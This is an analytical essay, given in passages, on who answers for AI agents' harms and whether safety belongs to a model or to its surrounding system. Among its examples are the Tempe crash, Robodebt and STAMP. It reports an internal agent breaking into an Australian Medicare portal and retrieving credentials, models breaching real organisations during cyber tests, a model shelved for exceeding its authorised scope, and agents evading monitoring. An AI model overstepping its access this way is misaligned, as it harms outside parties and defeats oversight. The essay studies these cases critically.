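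A full test would need a very large number of patients. In a study with four equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest average effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. An equally large interaction would therefore take more than 400,000, which is about as many visits as Penda has in a year. Researchers could use far fewer patients if they measured something common, such as treatment errors, and checked that fewer recorded errors meant better care.

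### Might a better model be enough?

The best evidence for the technological imperative comes from Demirer and colleagues. They followed developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release in 2025. Their gain in output shrank and then levelled off over two successive models, but rose sharply when a third, Opus 4.5, came out. Early users of an older tool, whose model did not change during the period, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the growth came from better models and less from practice.

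A study by He and colleagues also found growing gains, but linked them to each developer's accumulated use of AI. They tried to isolate the effect of new models but could not. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no release, they found as large an effect as for the real releases. The company was rapidly increasing its use of AI throughout, so almost any date looked like a turning point. Demirer and colleagues' group of early adopters provides clearer evidence, though these developers too might have changed how they worked when Opus 4.5 arrived. Their result also concerns changes to code, and a model that doubles the number of changes may increase software releases much less.

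A better model would help most where the current one gives bad advice. In the Nairobi trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23.2 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. More accurate alerts could do little about this unless clinicians also trusted them more. A stronger model might still detect problems that this one missed, which a review of alerts can't reveal.

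One could still argue that these organisational obstacles are temporary. The software company took about ten months to reach its target, and by then AI systems were doing much of the reviewing. Future models may write code that needs less checking, or take over more of the later stages. He and colleagues compare the delay with the years firms waited for the computers they bought between the 1970s and the 1990s to pay off.

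That history only partly supports the argument. The computers brought benefits in firms that also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. The obstacles were temporary because those firms removed them, and a firm that only waited for faster computers might have waited a long time to benefit. At the software company, too, the shortage of reviewers eased because managers accepted less human review, and it is too early to know what problems that will cause.

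If better models are enough, the gap between well-organised and badly organised users of the same model should narrow with each new release over the next few years, even if the badly organised ones change nothing. If the socio-technical view is right, most of the gap should remain until the badly organised users reorganise.

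## Who answers for what a machine with delegated autonomy does?

When an AI agent's results depend partly on the organisation around it, it seems reasonable to expect that organisation to answer for any harm. But a learning machine can do things nobody intended or foresaw, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for them.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, which holds that a person is responsible for something only if she has enough control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do. With ordinary machines, this divides responsibility fairly neatly. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire,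 but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules after leaving the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, the lift in an office tower learns from the building's traffic to shorten waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest possible average wait, but it could not have predicted or prevented this incident. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its errors are not simply product defects.

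Society must either give up learning machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", a class of harms over which nobody had enough control to be responsible. It already accepts a few such harms. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody blames him, and the public bears the cost. Matthias worried that such cases would become common as people came to depend on these machines.

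### What the people who deploy a machine can foresee

One reply is that people choose to deploy these machines, and can answer for that choice even if they could not predict each result. The hospital whose agent misgrades six referrals a day cannot predict which patients will be affected, but it can predict roughly how many, and it can decide whether a nurse should look for them. If it assigns no one and a patient waits twelve weeks instead of two, the patient can fairly ask the hospital to explain that decision.

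Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In a footnote, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as a different point, though it may be the main one for the person harmed. Another of his examples, a system that detects lung cancer, hardly seems to involve a gap. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. That choice may have been right, and either way the designers can explain and defend it.

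*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) takes this reply furthest, placing responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". It supports the claim by comparing modern AI with older artificial agents, including the Golem and the bronze giant Talos. Myths are good evidence that people have long worried about delegating authority to artificial beings, but they don't help much to identify who is responsible in a particular case.

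It can be difficult to say who is responsible for a harm even when humans made every decision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) connects AI agents with the "many hands" problem in business ethics, in which so many people contributed to a harm that no individual is clearly responsible for it. One company may have trained the rostering agent's model and another written its software, while the hospital set its permissions and a nurse gave it an ambiguous instruction. Each may have acted reasonably, given what they expected the others to do. A law could still make the hospital compensate anyone harmed, without proof of fault, but it would not settle whom the victims may justly resent.

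Philosophers disagree about how serious the responsibility gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think nobody can close it "fatalists", and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". *The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution has won general agreement. Ordinary people seem willing to spread the blame more widely than philosophers do. Earlier research summarised in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that they assign some of it to AI systems themselves, though less than to humans. That may suit an AI system's supplier, who loses nothing when people blame the software.

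Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This differs from the problem he described in 2004, because a company may have had plenty of control but be too powerful to hold to account.

### Moral crumple zones

In practice, somebody often gets the blame, although the idea of a responsibility gap implies that nobody will. Madeleine Clare Elish, one of the researchers who studied Sepsis Watch, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

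One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The pilots made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on them. But automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and then returned control to them in an emergency, much as Bainbridge had warned.

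Elish's examples show that this happens, but not how often. A careless operator could also use the idea as an excuse. It helps to ask whether a competent person in the same job could have prevented the harm, and whether she could realistically have stayed ready to do so for a whole shift. The two questions can have different answers, as they did in the first fatal crash between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian.

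### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the cause of the crash and published its findings in 2019.

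The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to stop false alarms from causing hard braking. At 43 miles an hour, a car travels about 19 metres in that time. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its test software was driving.

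Until about a second before the crash, Vasquez was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

It also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the videos that could have shown drivers using their phones. The other contributing factors it cited included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

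In 2019, the prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone imperfectly, because she had a working brake and probably enough time to use it. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly, made her do it alone and removed a safeguard that did not depend on her attention. Someone can be at fault and still take the blame for other people's faults. The NTSB attributed the crash to several parties, from the driver to the state government, but the criminal case ended with one conviction.

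### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to assess such arrangements before anyone is hurt. Like Matthias, they start from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of control. They are more hopeful than he is because they think people can control a machine without directing it at every moment, provided two conditions hold.

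The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and what its effects might be. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

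Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overriding reason not to hit a pedestrian, wherever she crossed, but the software responded to that reason only where its designers expected pedestrians. The one-second delay responded to another reason, avoiding needless braking. Vasquez was supposed to make up for these weaknesses, so the car and driver together might have met the condition if she had been watching. That is a weak form of tracking because it depends on a person's constant attention.

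Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez could expect blame if the car hit someone, but a test driver would not necessarily know how the software classified objects. The engineers knew about the delay, but they may have assumed that an alert driver would cover it. The managers who removed the second crew member may not have known how much the software depended on the remaining one. Nobody may therefore have fully met the condition, even though Uber's staff between them had all the necessary knowledge. On this theory, Uber should have made sure that someone with the power to stop the tests understood both the software's weaknesses and the limits of its drivers.

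*The Start Button Problem* objects that keeping control over a machine may sacrifice the benefits of automating the work. This objection applies well to having a person approve every action, but less to tracking and tracing, which don't require that. A bigger difficulty is deciding whose reasons are relevant when passengers want a smooth ride and pedestrians want an early stop.

### Robodebt

Machine autonomy played almost no part in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave totals for the year. If a recipient didn't supply better figures, the scheme could spread the year's earnings evenly across the fortnights and demand repayment of any apparent excess.

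An invented example, with simplified benefit rules, shows what was wrong with this. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit of A$500. His annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100:

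500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 50

Based on the average, he should have received only A$50 a fortnight. Under the scheme, he would be asked to repay 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

Robodebt's averaging rule ranks at the bottom of Simmler and Frischknecht's scale for technical autonomy, because anyone can reproduce its results by hand. Officials had used averages before, but they had also examined individual cases and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do most of this work, sometimes by finding payslips several years old, and errors that an official might have noticed became debts.

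The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it started, that raising debts in this way would not be consistent with the law. Tribunal members later overturned individual debts for the same reason, but the department neither appealed nor changed the rule. The people who found the errors had no power to correct their source, a problem that a table of variance control is meant to expose. In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the invalid debts at about A$1.76 billion, affecting roughly 433,000 people.

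The commission criticised several ministers and senior officials by name, and referred some people to other authorities in a sealed chapter. In 2024, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct, but those who had already left could not be demoted or dismissed. Taxpayers paid the compensation. Robodebt doesn't fit Matthias's description, because people with authority had the information they needed to stop it, but nobody could make them act on it in time.

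### Rules that require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that in some form require a person to check automated decisions, an obvious response to Robodebt. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may even make matters worse, because they let a government defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person can then be blamed if the system causes harm.

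Green would require an organisation to justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could use the system only with democratic approval.

This would take time, and voters might approve a bad system. Robodebt was government policy, and ministers defended it in public. But publishing the justification might well have made a difference, because the department would have had to explain why it was ignoring its own lawyers.

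The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies more on human oversight but divides the duties between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a serious risk. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

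The words "authority" and "support" partly meet Green's objection. If the Act applied to the rostering agent, a hospital could not tell a charge nurse to oversee it while leaving the IT department in control of the settings. But neither article requires the hospital to measure how many of the agent's errors she catches. People who know about automation bias can still be subject to it, so an organisation could train its staff and record their names without knowing whether their oversight works.

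These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July, delayed them, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and managing workers, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, will apply from 2 August 2028.

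### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission. The agent, an internal model, was researching medical spending, and the site published statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. Nobody at the company had told it to break in, so the case resembles the ones that worried Matthias. Most of the debate since then has been about what people did after they found out.

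Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, until 10 September. It sent the notice to an address for security reports from the public. Staff there opened it the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it a week later.

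At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling those affected, but conceded that it should have told them much sooner, even with incomplete information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

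Waiting for the facts is reasonable if it produces an accurate report, but the September email the agency had to wait for was wrong about something it urgently needed to know. The email said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Later that month, the company stated that the agent had retrieved some, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports.

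According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both conceded to parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report them. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it has not released the full report. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, but ministers promised to require it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they also plan a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

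The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This comes close to a legal answer to the responsibility gap, because prosecutors would have to show only that the company had neglected reasonable precautions, not that anyone there foresaw or intended what the agent did. Much would depend on what courts considered reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

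None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's liability for the June incident. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. So far, the company has answered for its agent mainly by explaining itself and apologising in public.

### Do AI agents need a new kind of management?

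Most organisations that use agents will face smaller failures, which their own managers have to deal with. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches, and published the results in *Agentic AI at Scale*. Sixty-nine per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. The organisers chose the panel, so the experts' arguments are more useful than the percentages.

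Those who agreed pointed to the speed, scale and opacity of AI agents. Jai Ganesh of Harman International argued that an agent, unlike human staff, needs explicit rules about what it may decide and when it must refer a decision to someone else. Shelley McKinley of GitHub added that existing workflows were not built for the speed of AI, so companies must redesign them to let people trace the AI's decisions and intervene.

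Several of those who disagreed objected to the question itself, saying that software can't be accountable, so talk of holding it accountable distracts from the people who make and use it. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, thought the problem wasn't new, because managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results.

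Dias is right that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse a manager, but his comparison leaves out how human employees help maintain accountability. They can object to an instruction or report a problem to someone more senior, and they have their own reputations to protect. A manager who replaces staff with agents may keep all her existing controls but lose this check, as the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest.

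Amit Shah of Instalily.ai thought that calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable person. Naming one person would have helped with Robodebt, where responsibility was spread across departments, but it can also go wrong, as it did in Tempe, where Uber had a named person in the car and the state prosecuted her. A hospital would be following Shah's advice if it made the charge nurse accountable for the rostering agent because she happened to be on duty when it failed. That is fair to her only if the hospital also lets her see the agent's error figures, change its settings and switch it off.

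## Is safety a property of the AI model or of the system around it?

A charge nurse with those powers has some control over the rostering agent. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur anywhere from the machine to the government that regulates it. If she is right, examining an AI model alone can't show whether it is safe. Some recent incidents fit her view well, but others involve a fault in the model that would be dangerous in almost any setting.

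### Accidents in which nothing failed

Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that began with a broken part or a human mistake, so they made parts more reliable and added spares. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at an English chemical plant that this approach would not have prevented. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of the water that cooled it. The program was supposed to leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the atmosphere.

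Every component, including the software, did what its designers had specified. Leveson concludes that safety differs from reliability. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens, but can't say whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to.

Leveson proposes stating the conditions that must always hold and designing the whole system to enforce them. Stating the right conditions is a large part of the work. For this reactor, her condition is that water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve first. Taken literally, that rule seems too weak, because water was already flowing during the accident, only too slowly. A program could obey the rule and still let the reactor overheat.

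*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a bigger accident, the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when the liquid they were using reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system then closed off the flare, which disposes of waste gas, to keep liquid out of it, but this also trapped the gas. Although the safety equipment worked as designed, the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves and the reactor exploded.

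The operators had no training in starting up the plant, and the instruments didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. An investigator could still easily have blamed them, because they had increased the heat when it was already too high. Tests had once shown that the liquid and the catalyst could not react, and everyone still believed this, but the catalyst's composition had changed and nobody had repeated the tests. A hospital that doesn't retest its AI agent after an update makes a similar mistake.

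### The referral office as a set of control loops

Leveson calls her theory STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a person or machine) acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. The controller chooses its actions using a "process model", its picture of the process's current state and how that state can change.

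An accident can happen when an operator's understanding of a system is wrong. In 1995, the pilot of an airliner approaching Cali in Colombia typed R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart labelled R. The computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed.

The referral office contains several loops, and some controllers are themselves under someone else's control.

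| Controller | Action | Feedback | How its picture could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Grades a letter | None, unless someone enters the corrected grades | It applies criteria that the clinic has since changed |
| Nurse | Changes a grade | Consultants' findings | She believes the agent flags every doubtful letter |
| Hospital manager | Sets the nurse's hours and authority | Number of letters cleared | He takes a low number of corrections to mean few errors |
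| Supplier | Updates the model | Test scores and complaints | It assumes that every hospital reviews the agent's grades |

All of these loops can miss outdated criteria, one of the variances in the referral office, even when the agent, the nurse and the clinic follow their instructions. If nobody tells the supplier about a change, the agent applies the old criteria with high confidence and doesn't flag the affected letters, so the nurse, who reads only flagged letters, never sees them.

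Analysts can look for such cases in advance with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method based on STAMP. They first agree which losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the control loops. They look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as a correction that the nurse makes after the clerks have booked the appointment. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action. The method overlaps with the table of variances, but it treats the manager and the supplier as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe.

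Analysts also have to ask what the feedback measures. Leveson describes accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which operators believed that a valve had moved because of an indicator that showed only that power had reached the valve. Similarly, an agent's message that it has "sent the referral" may confirm that it sent an email but not that the clinic received it.

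Leveson argues that limiting software to an advisory role does not stop it from being safety-critical, because a person who acts on its advice still relies on its picture of the process. Adding a second system to check the first can also create new problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the system that managed the two versions.

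Of the comparisons Leveson cites between STPA and an older method, the best involved a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team used HAZOP, a standard technique in which engineers look for dangerous deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a fault in the automation that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, working for less than half the time, found the fault without knowing about the fire.

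This is encouraging, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something. A fair comparison would also include plants where STPA had missed something. Leveson, who developed STPA, acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

She also defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety conditions, rather than by the probability of a failure. This makes sense for an explosion that has never happened. But a referral office can count its errors, and a manager choosing between another nurse and a better model needs those counts.

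### From the government to the ward

Leveson built on the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes the control of safety as a series of levels, with the government at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff and finally the hazardous work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down through the levels, while reports and observations pass up. Technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law, so the people at the upper levels often have an outdated understanding of the process they control.

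Rasmussen thought many major accidents happen because an organisation drifts towards danger under pressure to cut costs. One of his examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had designed the ship, added equipment, loaded the cargo, managed the passenger numbers, scheduled the crossings and changed the docking procedure. Each was trying to do a job efficiently, and none could see that their decisions had combined to let a single mistake sink the ship.

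The referral office could drift in the same way. The supplier makes the agent flag fewer letters because hospitals complain that it flags too many, the manager cuts the nurse's reading time because there are fewer letters to read, and the consultants stop reporting wrong grades because the form is tedious. Each change saves time, and an inspector who examined it alone might approve it.

Rasmussen's levels provide fewer ready-made categories than STAMP. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) counts this as an advantage when planning for work that doesn't exist yet, because fixed categories could restrict what analysts think of. It applies the levels to a hypothetical air force workforce of people and AI agents. But without a checklist, an analyst can't easily notice what she has left out.

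### Five ways to leave out the context

AI researchers reached similar conclusions when they tried to make algorithms fair. Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, a practice they call abstraction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is a mistake when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts, not of the tools they use. Leveson reasons the same way about the valve, although Selbst and colleagues drew mainly on sociological studies of technology. They describe five "traps" and illustrate them mostly with software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court hearing or commit another crime.

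| Trap | What designers overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | People whose decisions affect the result | Judges follow the software's advice in some cases and ignore it in others |
| Portability | Differences between places | A tool that suits one court moves to another with different concerns about fairness |
| Formalism | Meanings that a formula can't capture | Critics of one tool compared its error rates across groups, while its makers compared its accuracy, and mathematics can't decide which matters |
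| Ripple effect | Changes in how people behave | A judge who sees a risk score may give more weight to dangerousness and less to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | The option of not using technology | A court predicts who will miss a hearing without asking whether poverty is the reason |

Because of the framing trap, even a mathematical guarantee of fairness can hold for the software but fail for the court that uses it. Suppose the software recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow its recommendations for the first group but detain ten of the 60 in the second. The software's recommendation rates are still equal, but the court releases 60 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second.

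Ripple effects can differ even between similar workplaces. Selbst and colleagues cite research on two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners, where radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing power struggle. A designer who had studied only the scanner would not have predicted this.

Their main advice is that designers include at least one social element, such as a judge's decision, in whatever they analyse. This is modest and practical, but it gives no guidance on which element to include or when to stop adding more.

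### Testing more than the model

In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this thinking to safety tests in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They proposed testing AI at three layers. The capability layer covers what the system produces and how it behaves technically. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effect on institutions and society once many people do.

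A capability test of the referral agent would run it on old letters with agreed grades. A test of human interaction would measure how many urgent patients the nurse and the agent miss together. At the systemic layer, the hospital might study whether GPs start to exaggerate symptoms once they learn which words lead to an urgent grade. The agent could pass the first test and fail the other two. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety evaluations covered only the capability layer.

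Practice has changed unevenly since then. The clinical trial in Nairobi measured what happened to patients whose clinicians had an AI assistant, which is the kind of evidence the second layer requires. But *Defining AI Agents* observed in 2026 that most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy still relied on capability benchmarks.

Research on agents has a similar bias. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 surveys of the field published in 2025. Most focused on how agents work and where people could use them. A few discussed law and ethics, but usually without connecting them to technical design. These are surveys of research, so they reveal little about what companies test privately.

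Other researchers have begun to apply Leveson's methods directly to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that STPA helped identify hazards in a very simple type of control system that includes AI. It also cites a study in which STPA found causes that an unstructured analysis might miss. This is an easy standard to meet, since almost any systematic method should find more than an unstructured one. The paper doesn't compare STPA with other structured methods.

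*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive safety conditions for the most advanced models. One condition requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. This is sensible, but enforcing it requires measuring those capabilities and remeasuring them whenever the model changes. Analysing the system therefore increases the need for good tests of the model.

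*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats STAMP's usefulness for AI as an open question. It warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to mistake a system that passes it for a safe one.

### Can a model be unsafe in itself?

The system view's best-known slogan is the title of a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model is not shown when it writes the email. A developer could therefore prevent such misuse only by stopping the model from writing emails altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences elsewhere,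 such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

An agent that can open the linked page has some of the context that a simple text generator lacks, which weakens the argument a little. But a criminal can still have the agent write the email and then add the link himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents or reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task.

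Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings. This is compatible with much of the argument Cullen was answering. Road safety depends on drivers, roads and police as well as cars, but a carmaker that discovers weak brakes should still fix them.

Some safety problems come from the AI model itself. Suppose a model often exceeds its authority, for example by changing files that its user told it to leave alone. A company can restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, but the tendency will remain, and every other company that uses the model will have to contain it too. Cherns recommended controlling problems at their source, which here would mean changing the model.

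A rough calculation shows how the two approaches combine. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a day and exceed their authority in one task out of 1,000, and monitoring stops 95 per cent of these attempts. On average, one gets through every two days:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day

If the developer makes the model ten times less likely to exceed its authority, one unauthorised action gets through every 20 days instead of every two. The company could get the same result by stopping 99.5 per cent of these actions instead of 95 per cent. But its monitoring protects only its own agents, while a safer model protects all the developer's customers. Monitoring may also work less well on a more capable model, especially if the monitor relies on the model's own account of its work.

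Leveson's theory can describe such a defect. It treats developers as controllers too, with training as one of their actions and test results as their feedback, so a model with the wrong goal is evidence of inadequate control over its development. The reply is fair, but if any defect counts as inadequate control of something, no accident could count against the theory. The theory also gives developers no method for training a model that stays within its authority.

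In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is good evidence that developers can find some hazards before anyone outside the company uses a model. If safety depended entirely on the customer's circumstances, those tests could not have justified holding the model back from everyone.

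Whether a model exceeds its "authorised scope" depends partly on the system around it, because people set that scope and a model without access to tools could hardly exceed it. But a model can still be rejected for its own properties, just as engineers reject steel that is too brittle for most uses even though its strength matters only under a load. The system also mattered because someone had to run the tests, report the results and have the authority to stop a valuable product. Shelving a public release doesn't protect anyone from a model that the company continues to run internally, and the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal was also an internal model.

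### When a test reached real organisations

Sometimes a hazard requires both a fault in the system and a certain behaviour by the model. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests of their cybersecurity skills dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Such tests are supposed to confine the model to practice targets.

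Properly sealing the set-up would on its own have prevented all of the damage to outside organisations, and so would the model stopping when it encountered a real organisation. Asking what share of the damage was the model's fault therefore makes no more sense than dividing the factory's extra output between its machines and its reorganisation.

How bad the model's behaviour was depends on the information it had. If its instructions implied that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, it followed its specification, like the computer at the chemical plant. If it had clear evidence that the target was real and continued anyway, it lacked a safeguard that developers could reasonably want in any model. Developers could test for this safeguard by running several models in a sealed environment with the same signs of a real target and counting how often each one stops.

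Outside partners make a test harder to control. When one company supplies the model and another builds the test environment, each may assume that the other has checked the environment's boundary. Anthropic reported at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments. A pause removes the immediate danger, but before testing resumes, someone must be clearly responsible for checking the boundary and have the authority to stop a test at once.

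Testers can't detect such a breach from a score that only records whether the model reached its target, because the score doesn't show whether the target was real. They would need a separate record of any contact with the outside world, and someone to check it while the test is running. Otherwise, the affected organisation may notice the breach first.

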